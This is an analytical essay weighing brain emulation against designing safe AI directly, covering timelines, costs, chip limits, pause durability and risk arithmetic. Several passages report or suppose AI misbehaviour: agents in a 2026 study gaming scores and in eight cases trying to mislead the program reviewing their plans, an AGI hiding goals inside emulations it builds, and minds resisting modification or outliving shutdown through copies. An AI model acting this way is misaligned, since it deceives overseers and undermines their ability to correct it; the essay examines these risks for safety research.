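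Defenders of emulation can also argue that if Flourish is going to find the brain's learning algorithms anyway, an emulation project that finds them too does less additional harm. The author replies that an unusually determined project could still discover things that nobody else would have found, or find them sooner. But the author makes an exception for the case where Flourish or another group has already worked out the dangerous algorithms and not yet turned them into a powerful AI, because a project racing to emulate someone would then have little left to reveal. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when this had happened, because a company with such a discovery would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

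### Mapping motives and leaving learning alone

Byrnes agrees that an organisation trying to create human emulations would probably do harm, but he defends the narrower project of mapping connectomes. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he says he hopes people will reverse engineer the cortex later rather than sooner, but argues that better maps would still reduce the overall risk from AI.

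His reason is the division described earlier between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, so researchers can study it in small samples, and they have already done so in thousands of studies. A map of the whole brain would add little. It would also show the brain at a single moment, which might reveal what an animal knows but not how it works out something new.

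The steering circuits consist of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Byrnes says that specialists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first, but it would not replace that work. Marblestone and Payne similarly argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the best existing maps cover small blocks of cortex and miss the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Mapping those structures could help people design better reward functions for AI.

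Byrnes decides which research to push by asking whether its discoveries are necessary for building AGI. He thinks discoveries about learning algorithms are, so publishing them early only saves AI developers time. But a developer can build an AGI without knowing why people are kind. Almost everyone in the field ignores that question, so it may remain unanswered unless people who care about safety work on it.

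The essay partly agrees about maps, but objects that an emulation project would map the cortex along with everything else, and that publishing the result would probably make partial emulations easier. It adds that many people have accepted a little acceleration in return for a lot of safety, and been wrong. It compares funding such work to buying a used car, because there is probably a good one on the lot but the buyer can't tell which. Byrnes answers that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to refuse them all. Almost any published safety research might help AI developers a little.

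The underlying disagreement is about time. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and gives a rough example of a bad trade in which a 30-year pause is shortened to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of learning to make AI safe. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come sooner and that nobody can stop basic research everywhere. He also expects a bare human connectome to take until 2040 or 2050, so he thinks researchers who might need one should start now. I find his argument persuasive for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the steering circuits are. I find it weaker for a map of the whole brain, because that includes the part he would like people to understand last.

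### Probes inside a living brain

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, looked for a technology that would help emulation more than it helped brain-like AI. He started from Bostrom's view that brain-like AI is the most dangerous of the three main routes to AGI. It is messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align, but it lacks the compassion a copied person would have. As AI came to resemble a human brain more closely, safety would therefore fall at first and then rise steeply near an exact copy, in a J-shaped curve. Bostrom concluded that even someone who thinks emulation is safer might do better to promote AI built from scratch, because work on emulation could produce brain-like AI instead.

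Eth accepts this as a general rule but thinks one technology is an exception:

| Input | AI built from scratch | Brain-like AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Needed | Needed | Needed, probably in larger amounts |
| Neuroscience | Not needed | Needed, mainly for general principles | Needed, mainly for details |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Not needed | Useful | Probably essential |

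The probes, which don't exist yet, would be tiny devices that monitor activity inside and between neurons in a living brain. Eth argues that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, where current scanners can't observe it, and that slicing a dead brain shows its structure but not its activity. An emulation project would need to capture these details, while a developer of brain-like AI could ignore many of them or invent substitutes.

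Eth admits that probes would also help brain-like AI to overtake AI built from scratch. But he expects brain-like AI and emulation to arrive fairly close together, and AI built from scratch is more likely to arrive at a quite different time. Suppose brain-like AI would arrive two years before emulation, and AI built from scratch about twenty years before or after both. Speeding up emulation by three years relative to brain-like AI would put emulation first, but speeding up brain-like AI by three years relative to AI built from scratch would not change their order. Eth also thinks that speeding up a safer technology works better than trying to slow a dangerous one, since calls to slow down may provoke a backlash or leave the field to less careful people. The 2026 essay is more hopeful about treaties, professional norms and social stigma.

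This works only if emulation can arrive before brain-like AI. If the knowledge needed for an emulation always includes enough to build brain-like AI, as the 2026 essay suggests, faster probes would bring both forward without changing their order. The probes may also not be essential. Eth notes that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed combining automated scanning of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on living neurons, though he is very doubtful that this would capture enough detail.

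His case also conflicts with Byrnes's. Byrnes thinks connectomes are fairly safe because they are snapshots and don't show a brain learning. Probes that recorded synapses in a living brain could show it learning. These are the measurements an emulation most needs for its update rules, but a company could also use them to look for the brain's core algorithm.

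## Could emulation arrive in time to matter?

Emulated people could help make AI safe only if they started work before someone built an AGI that nobody could control. Most forecasts put AGI a decade or more ahead of the first human emulation. That order might not matter if people still controlled the first AGI and used it to build the emulations. Emulation might also come first if governments paused AI development for long enough.

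### Dates for a fly, a mouse and a person

Schons gives dates and budgets for each stage on the way to a human emulation:

| Brain | Date if things go well | Date if they go badly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | 2029 to 2034 | Not given | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | 2040s | About $1 billion, possibly $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s | Tens of billions of dollars, possibly hundreds |

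Schons calls the mouse and human estimates optimistic, and both assume earlier success with a smaller animal. His human date is for a generic brain, not a particular person's. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adds that he seems to have in mind an emulation that can't learn. That may be unfair, because he lists changes in the brain's wiring among the things any viable emulation must include. Either way, a copy of a trusted volunteer would come later than the late 2040s, and nobody has estimated how much later.

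In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave similar estimates of three to eight years for the fly and the fish, and "a few decades" for a human. This isn't independent support, because one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report that Schons led. For an older forecast, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) ran a model many times with different random assumptions and counted the results. Sandberg's median date was 2064, according to the reference page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

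Neuroscientists in general expect it to take much longer. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in 2024. The median participant expected an emulated worm in about 2045, a mouse in 2065 and a human in 2125. The survey presented emulation as a test of whether the brain's structure stores memories, so participants were probably imagining a copy that kept the original's memories. They also answered before Google released its program for checking neuron maps. Only about 8% of the people invited took part, and most were not specialists in emulation. Even so, the gap is large. Schons expects a fly within eight years, while the median neuroscientist expected to wait two decades for a worm.

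In the same survey, the median participant gave around a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, create a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. This is a more basic doubt, because better microscopes won't help if the structure doesn't hold enough information.

The startup Eon Systems has the most ambitious timetable. In March 2026 it said it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Eon's published brain model is based on the 2024 Berkeley model, and the company had not released the part that connects it to the body. Emulating a mouse by 2028 would require a wiring diagram that doesn't exist. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain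 by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for mapping a whole one by 2033.

Some projects sound like emulation but have a different goal. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model that learns to match such data would probably be a simulation, so finishing it in the early 2030s would not mean that emulation had arrived.

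### Dates for AGI

AGI forecasts also use different definitions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An Automated Coder would fall short of AGI because it covers only one profession, but it would probably speed up the rest of AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update from the project shortened its timelines slightly.

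The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten (2031 to 2036). It doesn't define AGI precisely, but assumes that an economically transformative AGI would do mental work for not much more than human wages. The 2026 essay against emulation research forecasts that AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away.

Someone who accepts the short AGI forecasts would expect emulation to arrive at least a decade after AGI, even on Schons's optimistic dates. If AGI comes after 2046, the two could arrive close together, but only if the first human emulation is on schedule and a copy of a particular person soon follows.

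### If nobody slows AI down

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI will still not exist in 2050, and a 5% chance that someone will have emulated a particular person by then. If the two are independent, the chance that the world has emulated people and no AGI in 2050 is

0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

The timelines for AI and emulation are probably not independent. Anything that held AI back for 25 years, such as a shortage of chips or a long economic slump, would probably delay emulation too.

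More money would help, but probably not quickly enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and no more than 5,000 when related fields are included. If the core group grew by a fifth every year, it would take ten years to reach 3,000. The memo's author thinks that spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as the AI industry does today, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI. If AGI is less than five years away, the author expects even a billion dollars to have almost no useful effect, because new laboratories take years to build and staff.

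AI could speed up the work before AGI arrives. Schons expects large gains in some places, but doubts that they will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows, and many of the necessary skills take researchers years of practice to learn. If a human emulation would otherwise take 22 years and AI did half of the work instantly, the other half would still take 11 years. That would move the date to about 2037, which is still later than the memo's most likely dates for AGI.

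### AGI as the builder

If AGI comes first and people can still direct it, they could ask it to finish the job. The memo assumes that AGI would make tracing neurons and designing experiments almost free. That would leave physical steps that mostly have to happen in order:

| Step | Fastest | Slowest | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the functional model | 3 months | 12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
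| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2 months | 4 months | Correcting a mistake takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |
| **Total** | **7 months** | **20 months** | |

The fastest version of the first step needs two batches of neurons, one to work out the update rules and one to check them. It assumes that computer simulations can replace most of the experiments. If they can't, the AGI would need three or four batches. The memo rounds the total to about six months as a very optimistic estimate and says it could easily take more than twelve.

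Scanning a brain in three months instead of a year would require about 64,000 microscopes of a kind nobody yet makes. Manufacturers now build a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. In the fastest case, factories would have about five months to produce them while the earlier steps were under way. The memo budgets roughly $10 billion for equipment, which could plausibly cover the parts, but five months is a very short time to create an industry.

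The schedule also leaves too little time to catch slow changes in character. If a careful project spent six months testing monkeys and a year observing the first emulated person, the slowest case in the table would grow from 20 months to more than three years. The memo's summary says "several years after AGI", which seems a better guide than its fastest case.

Could a superintelligence avoid all this by scanning a living brain? The memo's author doubts it, while admitting to not having looked very hard for alternatives. One argument is that a brain holds too much information to extract without damage. The memo estimates that a human brain has 170 trillion synapses and that each takes about 100 bits to describe:

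170 trillion × 100 bits ≈ 2 petabytes

Spread over a year, however, that is only about 540 megabits a second, which a good home internet connection can carry. The main obstacle is therefore not the amount of data but getting a signal out of every cubic micrometre of a living brain without harming it, and no known method comes close to doing this. X-rays can already image preserved tissue in fine detail without slicing it, but only in samples a few hundredths of a millimetre across. At the current rate, imaging a whole human brain this way would take millions of years.

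A delay of one to three years might be acceptable if the AGI stayed under control and nobody built a more dangerous one in the meantime. But the AGI would have worked out the emulated person's update rules, traced her neurons and written the software she runs on. If it had hidden goals, it could build them into her, and the people checking her would depend on tools the AGI had made. She could therefore be a reliable check on AGI only if people could verify the AGI's work without relying on those tools.

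### How long would a pause have to last?

If a pause began before AGI, researchers would have roughly today's tools. On Schons's optimistic timeline, they would need more than 20 years to emulate a generic human, and longer to copy a particular person and test the copy. Twenty-five years is a hopeful estimate for the whole task. If the pause began after AGI, two years might be enough, provided governments let existing AI systems work on emulation and banned more powerful ones.

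A pause has to survive changes of government, wars and cheating for as long as the work takes. If its chance of collapsing is the same every year, its chance of lasting is:

| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 78% | 61% |
| 3% | 94% | 47% | 22% |
| 10% | 81% | 7% | 0.5% |

A fairly shaky agreement to pause could last long enough to build emulations with AGI's help, but without that help it would have to be one of the most stable agreements in history. The emulated people would then need time to do their research. Present hardware might let them run at up to about five times normal speed. At that speed, if the theory of safe AI took 200 years of work, the pause would have to last another 40 years.

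One emulated person needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, about as many as a large AI training run. If an agreement allowed emulation, inspectors would also have to distinguish a data center running a person from a similar one training a forbidden AI.

The memo calculates how much it would help to spend money on emulation now, before a pause that starts after AGI. It assumes that emulations then take *T* months to build, that early spending saves *d* months, and that the pause has a chance *h* of collapsing each month. The spending makes the difference only if the pause would have collapsed during the months saved, which has a probability of roughly

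*h* × *d* × e^(−*h* × *T*)

With *T* at 12 months, this is largest when *h* is one twelfth. The author estimates that $100 million would save only 0.3 months, since AGI would redo most of the work anyway, and so it would make the difference at most 0.9% of the time. The memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. It then supposes a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that politics permits a pause if they are, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time:

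0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

The author, who describes the inputs as guesses, concludes that the investment is probably not worthwhile. The figure is low mainly because AGI would do nearly all the research. If a pause began before AGI, early research would save years instead of days. With a 10% risk of the pause collapsing each year, shortening the work from 25 years to 20 would raise the chance of finishing from 7% to 12%. So the case for funding emulation now depends heavily on whether a pause would start before or after AGI.

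Funders of brain emulation would have to begin with small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording the activity, wiring and chemistry of the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details an emulation needs. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the field must answer that question before moving on to mammals. The zebrafish project at Harvard, Google and Janelia has cost more than $10 million since 2019, although later projects should be much cheaper. Funders would also have to pay to develop cheaper ways to map mammal brains and ways to infer what a neuron does from its structure.

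Research on update rules needs separate funding. According to the memo, it is the most valuable early investment but also the least likely to succeed, because almost nobody is doing it and it may require AI that is already close to AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues think specialised research organisations and startups with reliable long-term funding may suit this sort of engineering better than university laboratories. A mouse emulation would come next, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and governments could then decide whether the results justified spending tens of billions on a human one.

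### How many people could run at once?

The memo measures the world's AI hardware in units of the H100, Nvidia's 80-gigabyte chip. It uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Its central estimate is that one emulated person needs 20,000 of them, so all the chips in the world could run

100,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5,000 people

The figure of 20,000 assumes that engineers can leave out the weakest synapses. If they can't, the higher memory requirement could raise it to 62,500:

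| Chips per person | People on all chips | People on 1% of chips | People on all chips at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| 62,500 | 1,600 | 16 | 1 or 2 |

The last column assumes that adding chips can increase speed without limit, but it can't. At five times normal speed, the computer has 20 microseconds for each step of the simulation. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves about 9 for messages between chips. At ten times normal speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes. More chips would shorten the updates, but the time needed to send messages would still limit the speed.

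These limits make the four-year lead much less valuable. Fifty emulated people running at five times normal speed on 1% of the world's chips would each live through 20 years, for a total of 1,000 years of experience. The higher memory requirement would reduce this to 16 people and 320 years. That is comparable to a decent research institute, but far less than the 4,000 years per person that Salamon described.

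It would also be very expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, running one person on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, and running fifty costs about $17.5 billion a year. According to the memo, an emulated person costs 40 to 200 times as much per hour of experience as a senior professional at $200 an hour. This understates the gap, because the emulated person would presumably need to sleep and rest. Fifty emulated people at five times normal speed would do about as much work in a year as 250 biological experts, whom a project could hire for around $100 million. With 62,500 chips per person, the emulated team would cost about $55 billion a year.

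AI systems can do far more work on the same hardware. A copy of a leading AI model needs perhaps 8 to 16 chips, so the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulated person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. At the higher memory requirement, the chips for one person could run 3,900 to 7,800 copies. Even if future models need 100 chips each, those chips could still run several hundred. The memo also estimates that a model would write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person would take several hours and cost about a million times more. Emulating people therefore makes economic sense only for work that people would refuse to leave to either an AI or a human expert.

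The chip forecast is for 2027, so these calculations assume that AGI arrives soon and builds emulations quickly. If human emulation takes until the late 2040s, computers may be much better by then. Doubling the world's computing and memory every two years for 20 years would increase them about a thousandfold, so 1% could run 50,000 emulated people instead of 50. But AI systems would benefit from the same growth, so emulated people would still be far more expensive to run than AI.

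Engineers might also reduce the cost by distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. The memo cites Carlsmith's estimate that the brain's mental work may need about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed biological simulation uses. If distillation cut the number of chips by the same factor, running one person would take 20 chips and cost $40 an hour, less than the human expert. According to the memo, distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds, but it is much less certain to capture how her beliefs would develop over years. To learn that, the network might need records of the full emulation living through those years, at full cost. The network would also be learning to imitate her behaviour, so a project would have less reason to trust it than the full emulation.

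## How does this route compare with designing a safe AI directly?

Direct design has a long record of failures because companies keep training, testing and releasing AI systems, while emulation has none because nobody has emulated a person. This makes it easy to compare a real method, with all its visible faults, to an imagined one that works as planned.

### What each route has to get right

Everitt and colleagues collected the problems that several research groups thought direct design must solve. An AGI needs the right goals and must keep them as it changes. It should also be corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to fix a mistake. The main attraction of emulation is that a faithful copy of a decent person would start with tolerable goals, but she might not keep them. She could also be less corrigible than a well-trained AI, because a person who thinks her employers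 are wrong may refuse to let them modify her mind.

Some problems on the list are much the same on either route. Shutting down an AGI may not stop helper programs it has created, just as shutting down an emulated person wouldn't stop copies she had already sent elsewhere.

Mineault and colleagues note that a detailed brain simulation would be meant to provide robustness, specification and assurance together, by reproducing everything that makes a human mind safe. But the simulation would have to capture all of it, and they expect such simulations to be many years away and very inefficient. They also warn that copying only the brain's general principles could miss details that safety depends on.

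| | Emulated people | Direct design |
|---|---|---|
| What must be right | The scan, the functional model and the choice of person | Goals that hold up in new situations and after further training |
| How people check it | Emulated animals, staged tests, the volunteer's past life | Benchmarks, audits, partial reading of the network's internal activity |
| How they correct errors | Restart a saved copy, or spend months improving the model | Retrain, sometimes within hours, if the system doesn't resist |
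| Time | Probably after AGI | Must be ready when AGI arrives |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars or more | Small for each repair, on top of building the AI |
| Who gains power | The people copied and whoever runs the computers | Whoever gives the AI its orders |

Either route could give a few people a great deal of power. An obedient AI would add to its owner's power, while an emulated person would have her own wishes and might clash with the people running her. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports on a meeting of more than sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley. The report's table of benefits and risks lists concentration of power and value drift as dangers of making biological people smarter, but not of emulation. This is odd, because someone who thinks fast and can copy herself would seem to increase both dangers more. The table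 also lists solving alignment as a benefit of accurate emulation, on the grounds that "humans of high enough fidelity are aligned with humans", though history has many counterexamples.

### Is direct design infeasible?

In 2010, direct design meant looking for a mathematical theory that would let programmers prove an AI would keep its goals. The leading companies have hardly tried this. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, 19 were about interpreting what happens inside trained networks, and only two were about systems that are safe by design, for example because of a formal proof. The count leaves out unpublished work, but Delaney and colleagues also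 saw little reason for companies to do much more research on safety by design later. The practical question is therefore whether developers can make AI safe by training and testing it.

The record for 2026 is mixed. OpenAI shelved a planned model and paused training after safety failures. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release.

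These failures are evidence against direct design, because both companies had strong reasons to avoid them. But the developers were also able to stop, investigate and change their methods, which the seed AI argument assumed would be impossible.

The best evidence in favour of direct design appeared in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again.

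The study measured progress on each test as

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. The geometric mean multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so it falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, and an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only one kind of lie.

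The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

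The repairs lowered all ten models' scores on following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The study's safeguard could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extended training on other tasks.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. That 65% is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples, but the score comes from an automated audit, and Anthropic's own incidents show that audits can miss serious faults.

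People have called direct design infeasible for several reasons, and the 2026 evidence affects each differently. The objection that nobody can write down human values has lost most of its force, because developers no longer try to. The objection that nobody can verify the result looks stronger than before. Lack of time seems less serious for faults that a test can score, since agents can try 150 remedies in two days. Nobody knows yet whether the theory of safe superintelligence is beyond human researchers. "Infeasible" is therefore too strong, since developers can often train out a fault once they know how to measure it. But they can't yet be confident of finding every fault that matters.

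### AI researchers as delegates

Emulated researchers appealed to people who wanted faster and more numerous minds to work on AI safety. AI systems can now do some of that work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help to build their successors could also help to align them. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias with very little human help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

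In the August study, running one of these agents cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, while the human researchers received $150. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulated person would cost about 10,000 times as much as an agent.

Supporters of emulation could reply that their concern was having researchers they had reason to trust, not price, and that AI agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually the agent had re-run the same model to try to get a better score by luck. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and future agents might.

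Trust in a researcher matters more when nobody else can check the work. If an agent proposes a way to stop an AI from flattering people, a separate program can measure whether the flattery has stopped, so the agent's character hardly matters. No such test exists for the claim that an AI will stay loyal once nobody can switch it off. People would have to rely partly on the researcher's judgement and honesty, so an emulated person with a good reputation might have an advantage. The case for emulation is therefore strongest for the questions that are hardest to check, and the answers to some of those may determine whether the future goes well.

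Chen and colleagues also worry that some failures may first appear in a powerful new model, before anyone has written a test for them, and that others may show up only after days of work. If each attempt took two days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need 60 days to make 150 attempts. Meanwhile, developers might make the models more capable faster than the agents could make them safe.

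Adding more agents may help less than it seems. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

If emulation comes after AGI, anyone who prefers emulated researchers because they distrust AI would still depend on AI to build the emulations. Designing safe AI directly would already have to be working fairly well, so the emulated researchers could help check AI but would not remove the need to rely on it.

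### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

If emulation did come first, humanity would face the two transitions that worried Bostrom. Let *r*₁ be the risk of catastrophe when emulation arrives, *r*₂ the risk when AI follows, and *r*₀ the risk of going straight to AI. The earlier condition for emulation first to be safer then becomes

1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) < *r*₀

As an illustration, take *r*₁ = 0.1, *r*₂ = 0.2 and *r*₀ = 0.3. The total risk with emulation first is

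1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

and the gain, *g*, is 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02. In this example, emulated people reduce the danger of AI by a third, which would be a great achievement. Yet the overall risk falls by only two percentage points, because the arrival of emulation is dangerous too.

Small changes in these figures can make emulation first the more dangerous order. With the other figures fixed, this happens if *r*₁ is above 12.5% or if *r*₂ is above about 22%. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely.

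The danger of the direct route matters even more. Suppose that emulated people would reduce the AI risk by a third, whatever it was, and that their own arrival carried a 10% risk. Going through emulation would then be safer only if the direct route carried a risk above 25%. If the direct risk were 60%, emulation would lower the total risk by 14 percentage points, but if it were 20%, emulation would raise the total by two. So progress in designing safe AI directly weakens the case for emulation, even if emulation becomes no harder to achieve.

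*Superintelligence 27* lists other beliefs that favour promoting emulation: that brain-like AI isn't much of a worry, that a world with several competing powers would be tolerable, and that emulation and AI will arrive at about the same time. Timing presumably matters because promoting emulation could then change which comes first.

The formula leaves out the risk of other catastrophes during the wait. Bostrom considers these background risks small compared with the risk from AI, but according to the reading guide, Kenzi Amodei suspects they are larger than Bostrom thinks. If going through emulation added ten years of waiting, with a 0.2% risk of some other catastrophe each year, the total risk in the example would rise from 28% to about 29.4%, eliminating most of the gain.

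### When would the research be worth its risk?

Even a positive gain is worth something only if emulation research succeeds in time. Call the chance of that *p*. If the research fails, it may still have made the world more dangerous, mainly because AI developers could use a partial brain emulation. Let *h* stand for that added risk. The research pays only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

With a 5% chance of success and a gain of 0.02, the left side is 0.001. The added risk must therefore stay below 0.001 ÷ 0.95, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Other assumptions give different limits:

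| Assumption | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₀ | Gain, in percentage points | Limit on *h* if *p* = 5% | Limit on *h* if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 10% | 20% | 30% | 2 | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| Emulation is safer | 5% | 20% | 30% | 6 | 0.32% | 0.06% |
| Emulated people help more | 10% | 10% | 30% | 11 | 0.58% | 0.11% |
| AI is twice as dangerous | 10% | 40% | 60% | 14 | 0.74% | 0.14% |
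| Emulation is more dangerous | 15% | 20% | 30% | −2 | Never pays | Never pays |

Nobody knows what *h* would be for a real project. As a rough illustration, suppose that each year AGI arrives sooner adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Research could then bring AGI forward by about 38 days before reaching the limit in the first row.

The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million would cause about a day of acceleration. That is well within the limit, but $100 million would not give anything close to a 5% chance of emulating people in time. A $100 billion programme might, but the memo's formula gives two years of acceleration for it, which is about twenty times the limit. Even if diminishing returns reduced the acceleration by three quarters, it would still be about five times the limit.

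A durable pause in AI development would make success much more likely. If it raised the chance of success to 50%, the research would be worthwhile as long as *h* was below two percentage points. A leak would probably also do less harm while a ban on advanced AI was in force.

This test compares emulation research with doing nothing, so passing it would not be enough to justify the spending. In the first row, the expected benefit is at most 0.05 × 0.02, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the same money could reduce the risk of the direct route by more than that, it would be better spent there, even if emulation research were harmless.

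### Where people stand now

Experts on digital minds mostly don't expect emulation to compete with direct design. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) summarises their reasons for thinking that emulations won't arrive soon and, if they arrive at all, will probably do so in the distant future or after AGI. One respondent cited part of the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, as an example of researchers failing to meet ambitious goals. The experts also thought AI could speed up emulation.

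People who want to use brain technology for AI safety have been more interested in emulation, though not confident about it. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour meeting where 16 researchers and specialists compared emulation with five other approaches, such as enhancing human abilities, studying how people form values and using brain signals to reward an AI. They thought the approaches that would do most for AI safety were also the least feasible and slowest. They agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain approaches.

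A funder should not rely much on these rankings. Participants ranked impact assuming that each approach would work, which favours approaches that are unlikely to succeed. They ranked feasibility assuming that good enough brain technology already existed, which removes much of the difficulty of emulation. Each working group ranked only one quality, and nobody volunteered to rank cost, so the organisers did it.

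The workshop's organisers favoured exploring many approaches over relying entirely on one as expensive as emulation. They pointed out that companies might fund emulation anyway, for medicine or entertainment. But such companies might see no reason to keep dangerous results secret. The technology could also worsen inequality if only a few people had access to it.

The Berkeley workshop in 2024 produced much more optimistic figures:

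| Approach | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed human emulation | $2 billion to $4 billion | About 10 years |
| Human model based mainly on recordings and behaviour | $1 billion to $2 billion | 7 years |
| AI agents trained to care about others | $1 million | 3 years |

Rao calls these ballpark estimates and says participants didn't all agree on them. Schons's later estimates for a human emulation are far less optimistic. The model based on recordings would be closer to a simulation than an emulation, so there would be less reason to trust it. Training AI agents to care about others is a form of direct design that borrows from neuroscience. By the ballpark estimates, it costs at least two thousand times less than a detailed emulation.

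Another group at the workshop discussed making biological people smarter. One of its members was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who apparently wrote the 2026 essay against emulation research. The group thought scientists could edit the genes of human embryos for higher intelligence within five years, for under $100 million. The children would need another twenty years or more to become researchers, so this plan would probably also come too late if AGI arrives soon. The group acknowledged that smarter people might also build unsafe AGI faster.

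Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, warned the same workshop that humans might still be at risk from AI even if they could connect their brains to it. Two years later he co-wrote the August 2026 study, in which AI agents did the safety research.
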